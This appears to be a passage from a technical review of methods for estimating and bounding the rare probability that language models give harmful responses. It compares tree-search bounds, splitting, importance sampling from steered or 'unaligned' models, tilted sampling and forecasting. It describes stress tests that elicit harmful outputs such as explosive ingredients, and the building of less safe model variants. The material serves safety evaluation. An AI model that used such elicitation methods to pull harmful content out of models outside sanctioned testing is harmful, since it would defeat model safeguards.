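For a fixed prompt, an evaluator who can read the model's next-token probabilities can prove some bounds. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats all possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds one token. It assumes that once a response is harmful, no continuation can make it harmless. The whole probability of a harmful branch then counts as harm, and adding the probabilities of harmful branches that don't overlap gives a lower bound on p that holds with certainty.

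Their program chooses which branch to extend based on the branch's probability and how closely the model's activations resemble those of harmful responses. The bound remains valid even if this guidance is wrong, because the program counts only branches that the judge has flagged. In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and a response counted as harmful if it named any of three listed chemicals. With a budget of about 1,000 tokens at the standard sampling temperature of 1, the search proved a lower bound of about 4 × 10^-7 on the probability of a harmful response. Direct sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses.

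The upper limits in this study are ordinary Clopper–Pearson limits. For the same test, the upper limit was 5.2%, more than 100,000 times the lower bound. Across the four published experiments, the upper limits ranged from 3.8% to 28%, corresponding to only about 95 and 11 complete responses, respectively. Nazeri and colleagues have therefore shown that certain harms are possible, but not that any of them is rare.

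Useful lower bounds are easier to obtain than upper bounds because a few harmful branches are enough. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of 32 positions, which gives 4.3 billion possible responses. To prove that p is at least 10^-6, the evaluator has to find about 4,300 harmful responses, but proving that p is at most 10^-6 means showing that all but about 4,300 are harmless. Once an opening is harmful, every response that begins with it counts as harmful, so the evaluator doesn't have to check them individually. The same shortcut doesn't work for harmless openings, because the rest of the response can still be harmful.

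In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of a safe response by always extending the most probable unfinished response. When these are converted to bounds on the probability of harm, the lower bound is the total probability of the responses known to be harmful, and the upper bound adds the probability of those still unresolved. They prove that no other order resolves all responses above a chosen probability with fewer model calls.

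The unresolved part remains large even for short texts. In a toxicity test with responses of at most 32 tokens, the average lower and upper bounds for Qwen3-4B were 9% and 32%. To save memory, the program also sets aside up to 1% of the probability at each extension and counts it as unresolved. With these settings, it can show that a prompt leads to harm more than 10% of the time, which was the purpose of the study, but it could almost never prove an upper bound near 10^-6.

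Wadhwa and colleagues extend the result to many prompts by checking 300 random ones and calculating Clopper–Pearson limits for the share whose risk exceeds 10%. In a privacy test, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts exceeded that risk for each of five models. If none of the 300 prompts had exceeded it, the one-sided upper limit on the share would still have been 1%.

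Splitting has the same asymmetry. A nonnegative estimate with mean p can exceed 20p at most 5% of the time. So whenever the estimate p̂ is unbiased, as with fixed levels and a valid kernel or with Weighted Ensemble, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that p is at least p̂/20, however badly the particles mix. For example, an estimate of 10^-6 gives a lower bound of 5 × 10^-8. The estimate gives no similar upper bound, because it can be far too low in almost every run and still be unbiased.

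### What a report must disclose

*Nested sampling for physical scientists* recommends reporting the number of particles, the stopping rule, the kernel settings and the software version, and suggests publishing the code and output. For a harm rate, readers also need to know what the evaluator sampled and how the judge scored it. A report should disclose:

- the exact version of the model, its system prompt, decoding settings and any safety filters
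- the reference distribution, where it came from, and whether one sample is a prompt, a reply or a whole agent run
- the judge, its instructions, the threshold q, its known error rates and how many final particles people reviewed
- the values of N, K and T, the kernel and its step size, the treatment of tied scores and the stopping rule
- the total number of calls and tokens, including pilot runs and runs that crashed or never finished
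- the number of moves in each run, with the observed and expected standard deviation, and both the pooled estimate and the average of the separate estimates
- the result of every check in this section, including failures, and a list of the checks that nobody did
- the upper limit, its confidence level, whether it is one-sided, and the limit from direct sampling alone
- which routes to harm the evaluator planted, and which known kinds of prompt the kernel cannot reach
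- the saved levels, scores, family lines and random seeds, with access for auditors if the responses are too dangerous to publish

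## Choosing between splitting and other estimators

For events with probability above about 10^-3, direct sampling takes no more calls than splitting and needs no kernel. For rarer events, the best method depends on whether the prompts or the responses vary, how much access the evaluator has to the model, and whether the evaluator needs an estimate, a bound or a forecast.

### Access to the weights: importance sampling

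If the prompt is fixed and the evaluator can run a modified copy of the model, importance sampling can take very few responses. As with random prompts, each harmful sample gets the weight f(x)/h(x), but here f(x) is the probability of response x under the tested model and h(x) its probability under an altered model that produces the harm often. With m responses from the altered model, the estimate is

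p̂ = (1/m) × Σ f(xᵢ)/h(xᵢ), summed over the harmful responses.

Importance sampling gives an unbiased estimate if the altered model can produce every harmful response that the tested model can. It needs no transition kernel and works with a yes-or-no judge.

The error depends on how often the altered model produces harm and how equal the weights are. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, derive a formula that amounts to

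CV² = (1 − r + V)/(mr),

where r is the share of the altered model's responses that are harmful and V is the squared coefficient of variation of their weights. If half the responses are harmful and all their weights are equal, 100 responses give an error of 10%, however small p is.

Equal weights are hard to achieve because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the altered model makes every token of a 100-token response 5% less likely, the weight of that response is 0.95^(−100), or about 169.

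A single large weight can ruin an estimate. Suppose p = 10^-6 and the harm can happen by two equally likely routes, but the altered model makes one far more common than the other.

| Route | Probability under the tested model | Probability under the altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^-7 | 0.5 | 10^-6 |
| B | 5 × 10^-7 | 5 × 10^-6 | 0.1 |

Of 1,000 responses, about 500 take route A and together contribute 5 × 10^-7 to the estimate. In 99.5% of runs, no response takes route B, so the estimate is half the true probability. In the remaining runs, one response with a weight of 0.1 adds 0.1/1,000 = 10^-4, so the estimate is about 100 times the true probability.

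The standard check is the effective sample size, which falls when the observed weights are unequal. It can't detect this problem because in 99.5% of runs every harmful response has the same weight, which puts the effective sample size at its maximum. Yang and colleagues warn that routes missing from the sample can make the true variance arbitrarily large even when the effective sample size is high.

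### Steered models at probabilities near 10^-4

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the researchers create the altered model by steering the tested model's activations towards unsafe behaviour. They keep the importance weights stable by blending the altered model with the tested one or letting the tested model finish the response. They choose one altered model using a tenth of the prompts and then use it for all of them, which spreads the computation for the search across the full set.

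The study covers five models and 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. With deterministic decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses per request, the model gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27%.

Importance sampling matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough for probabilities around 10^-4. At that probability, 500 direct samples would contain no harmful response 95% of the time. However, the reference values came from 10,000 direct samples, which would contain only one harmful response on average at 10^-4. The researchers also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harm. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about smaller probabilities.

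Some of the study's own estimates are far smaller. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5.0 × 10^-12, which direct sampling cannot check. The most harmful of 25 paraphrases had an estimate of 1.5 × 10^-3, which it can. Even a perfect estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to another.

### Trained models for events as rare as 10^-9

Iterative Unalignment (Yang et al.) trains the altered model instead of steering it. Training rewards a signal that tends to accompany the event and penalises departures from the tested model's next-token probabilities. The signal doesn't have to define the event, so the evaluator can start without examples of the harm.

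The researchers tested the method on 319 events in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters. In most cases, the event was that a particular token appeared in a response of 10 to 50 tokens. These events have no safety meaning, but their probabilities can be measured precisely. For each response, the researchers added up the probability at each step that the token would come next, stopping once it had appeared. Every response therefore added information, even if the token never appeared. For one event, about a million responses gave a probability of 4 × 10^-9 with an error of 0.7%.

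For events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7 in 50-token responses, the trained model needed about 1,100 responses to come within a factor of ten of the true value 95% of the time, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Including training, the method was about 950 times as efficient as direct sampling. However, a factor of ten is a much looser target than the 10% error in the running example, and the advantage shrinks as the target tightens.

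The method is a poor choice for common events, because training takes the same amount of computation however rare the event is. For an event with a probability of 2.6 × 10^-3, it took 59 times as much computation as direct sampling. The gain was also smaller for more complex events. It was 35-fold when three words had to appear in a fixed order (probability 1.25 × 10^-6), but 11-fold when they could appear in any order (3.7 × 10^-6). Harmful answers can take many more forms than this, so the gain for them may be smaller.

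The main assumption is that the training signal rises on every important route to the event. A signal that also rewards harmless responses only wastes samples, but a route that the signal misses becomes like route B in the example. Two symptoms of a missed route are occasional huge weights and an estimate that changes when the evaluator trains with a different signal.

The usual error measure, relative mean squared error, can hide such a failure. For one token with a probability near 10^-10, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet this measure showed the largest improvement over direct sampling. An underestimate can't be off by more than 100% on this measure, even if it is 1,000 times too low. Yang and colleagues therefore measure errors on a logarithmic scale.

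They also used their signal to guide a version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Over ten events with probabilities from 10^-9 to 10^-6, this method was slightly less efficient than direct sampling because most of the copies came from a few openings. A signal good enough to train an altered model may therefore still be a poor guide for choosing what to copy.

### A graded score without the weights: tilted sampling

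*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* presents a method that needs only a graded harm score and a model that can continue an unfinished response. It samples complete responses from the tilted distribution

f(x) × e^(βg(x))/Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A larger β favours higher scores. If the harm score has an exponential tail of rate 1, β = 0.9 changes the rate to 0.1. A quarter of responses then score above 13.82, instead of one in a million. Each has the weight Z × e^(−βg(x)), so the evaluator can correct for the tilt.

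Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so the method runs a Markov chain:

1. Cut the current response at a random position.
2. Let the model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new response with probability min(1, e^(β(new score − old score))). Otherwise keep the old one.

The model's probabilities cancel in the acceptance rule because the model generates the new ending. If the responses differ in length, the rule also includes the ratio of the lengths. For a fixed prompt, splitting could use the same rewriting step as its transition kernel, accepting any new response that scores above the current level.

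The researchers increase the tilt in ten stages and combine the results with ordinary samples, which also gives them the unknown constants Z. Neighbouring stages must produce overlapping scores, or the method can't connect the tail to the ordinary responses.

One test of tilted sampling used TinyStories-8M, a small story-writing model, to generate 100-token continuations of one prompt. One score was a readability index that estimates the age needed to understand a text, and the other was the continuation's log probability. Tilted sampling and direct sampling each used about 400 million tokens per score. Tilted sampling reached parts of the tail that were orders of magnitude rarer than those direct sampling reached, and its intervals in the tail were narrower relative to the estimates.

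The estimates far out in the tail were still rough. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of them by almost 100%, so the researchers trust only their order of magnitude. Chains tilted strongly towards unreadable text often got stuck on repetitive responses, such as a story that repeats the syllable "ru" more than 50 times. Once a chain reaches such an extreme response, it rejects nearly every new ending because the new ending scores lower.

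A yes-or-no score doesn't work, because the tilt can't move the chain gradually towards the event. A graded substitute may not be enough either. Yang and colleagues ran tilted sampling on five of their token events, using their training signal as the score. It gave reasonable estimates for the two most common events, which had probabilities of 6 × 10^-4 and 1.1 × 10^-5. For the other three, with probabilities between 1.4 × 10^-8 and 1.8 × 10^-6, none of the 128,000 responses contained the token. They note that chains can miss an event and still pass the Gelman–Rubin test, which checks whether separate chains agree. They used the same tilts for every event, so better-chosen tilts might have worked better.

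### Forecasts for prompts nobody has tested

An evaluator may want to know how bad the worst prompt will be after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* forecasts this from a much smaller test set. The method measures each test prompt's elicitation probability π and converts it to the score −ln(−ln π). It assumes that in the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls linearly with the score, so it fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions.

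For example, suppose that among 1,000 test prompts the highest elicitation probability π is 10^-3 and the tenth highest is 10^-5. The corresponding values of −ln π are 6.9 and 11.5, so a tenfold rise in rarity multiplies −ln π by 0.6. If the same factor applies to the next two tenfold rises, the worst of 100,000 user prompts will have a −ln π of 6.9 × 0.6² = 2.5, or an elicitation probability of about 8%, compared with 0.1% for the worst test prompt.

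The main test used prompts that a language model wrote to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a log-normal distribution. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted sampled responses that contained a key word. In that test, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

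The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, add that the test set must include the kinds of prompt that will score highest. If one prompt in 10,000 is of a particularly dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it, while 100,000 later prompts will include about ten.

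They tried the forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, scoring each by the probability that the response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to show a large error, extrapolating from 250 prompts to 2,050 gave a forecast about 60 times too low. Their analysis separates three sources of error: chance, which usually makes the forecast too high; a curved tail, which can make it too high or too low; and a kind of prompt missing from the sample, which makes it too low.

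An evaluator can look for a curved tail by forecasting from a small part of the test set and comparing the result with the rest. This check doesn't help if the whole test set lacks a dangerous kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tune the model until its forecasts become accurate, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. Unlike an outside auditor, a developer can do this before release.

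Schwarzer and Niekum also see a safety advantage in forecasting, because it can be done without having to produce the dangerous failures that splitting and importance sampling are designed to find.

### Extrapolation from a less safe model

In May 2026, researchers published a way to extrapolate from a less safe version of the same model when the prompt is fixed. At each token, they blend the raw next-token scores of the two models:

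blended score = a × (tested model's score) + (1 − a) × (less safe model's score).

At a = 0 the responses come from the less safe model, and at a = 1 from the tested model. The researchers measure the harm rate at values of a where harm is fairly common, fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extend the line to a = 1. If the rate is 10% at a = 0.5, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.7, the estimated rate for the tested model is 10^-6.

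One test of this method used Qwen 3 4B and a version altered to refuse less. The task was to predict whether the model would comply at least once in 100,000 attempts with harmful requests it had refused 100 times out of 100. The method was as accurate as direct sampling with up to 30 times as many responses, and more accurate than importance sampling from the less safe model. However, the accuracy measure depended only on how the method ranked the requests, so multiplying every estimate by 100 would have given the same result. The 30-fold saving therefore doesn't apply to estimating p itself.

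The straight line is an empirical pattern, and a published objection describes a harm that wouldn't follow it. Suppose the tested model calls users a "numbskull" once in a million responses and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. The less safe model often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". Moving towards the less safe model makes only "numbskull" more common, so extrapolating back to the tested model gives 10^-6, although the true rate is 1.1 × 10^-5. The points may still fit the line perfectly. To detect the error, the evaluator could repeat the extrapolation from a less safe model made in a different way, or compare the kinds of harm that the two models produce.

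The objection came with a proposal to limit how much the blend can raise the probability of any token. If the limit is a factor of 2 on each of ten tokens and the tested model writes the rest, no event can become more than 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely. A harm rate of 1% in the blend would then mean that the tested model's rate is at least about 10^-5, apart from sampling error, without assuming a straight-line relationship.

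### Matching the method to the situation

Direct sampling is the safest choice for an upper bound whenever its limit is low enough. Importance sampling supports the 95% lower bound p̂/20, as does splitting with an unbiased estimate. The two extrapolation methods give neither bound without further assumptions.

For a fixed prompt, importance sampling is a good option when the evaluator has the model's weights and knows what the harm looks like. Weighted Ensemble is better if the definition of harm may change, because its samples remain useful under a new definition, as Liu and colleagues showed. When the prompts vary, splitting needs a known prompt distribution, and the activation-based estimates described earlier apply only to single tokens. A forecast works with a plain sample of prompts, but it predicts the worst prompt more directly than it predicts the average harm rate.

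In the table, the range is the rarest event for which published tests had a direct reference value, except where it says otherwise.

| Method | What varies | Access needed | Range tested on language models | Main assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Prompts, responses or both | Responses | Any p, at a cost of about 1/p | The samples match real use | The rate after release differs |
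| Splitting on prompts | Prompts or both | Responses and a known prompt distribution | No estimates below 2 × 10^-4 | The kernel mixes and the score leads to the harm | Estimates change with a longer burn-in |
| Weighted Ensemble | Responses | Continuation of unfinished responses | About 10^-5 | The progress coordinate groups responses with similar prospects | Many zeros and a wide spread between runs |
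| Importance sampling, steered model | Responses | Weights | About 10^-4 | The altered model covers every route about equally | Rare, very large weights |
| Importance sampling, trained model | Responses | Weights and training | About 10^-9, for chosen tokens | The training signal rises on every route | Estimates change with the signal |
| Tilted sampling | Responses | Continuation of unfinished responses and a graded score | About 10^-5 | Chains mix and neighbouring tilts overlap | Stuck chains, or estimates that drift as chains lengthen |
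| Extreme-value forecast | Prompts | An elicitation probability for each test prompt | Up to 1,000 times as many prompts as in the test | The tail is straight and the test set has every important kind of prompt | Held-out prompts lie above the line |
| Extrapolation between models | Responses | Next-token scores of both models | About 10^-5, for ranking only | The log rate is linear and both models fail in the same ways | Points curve, or a second less safe model gives a different estimate |
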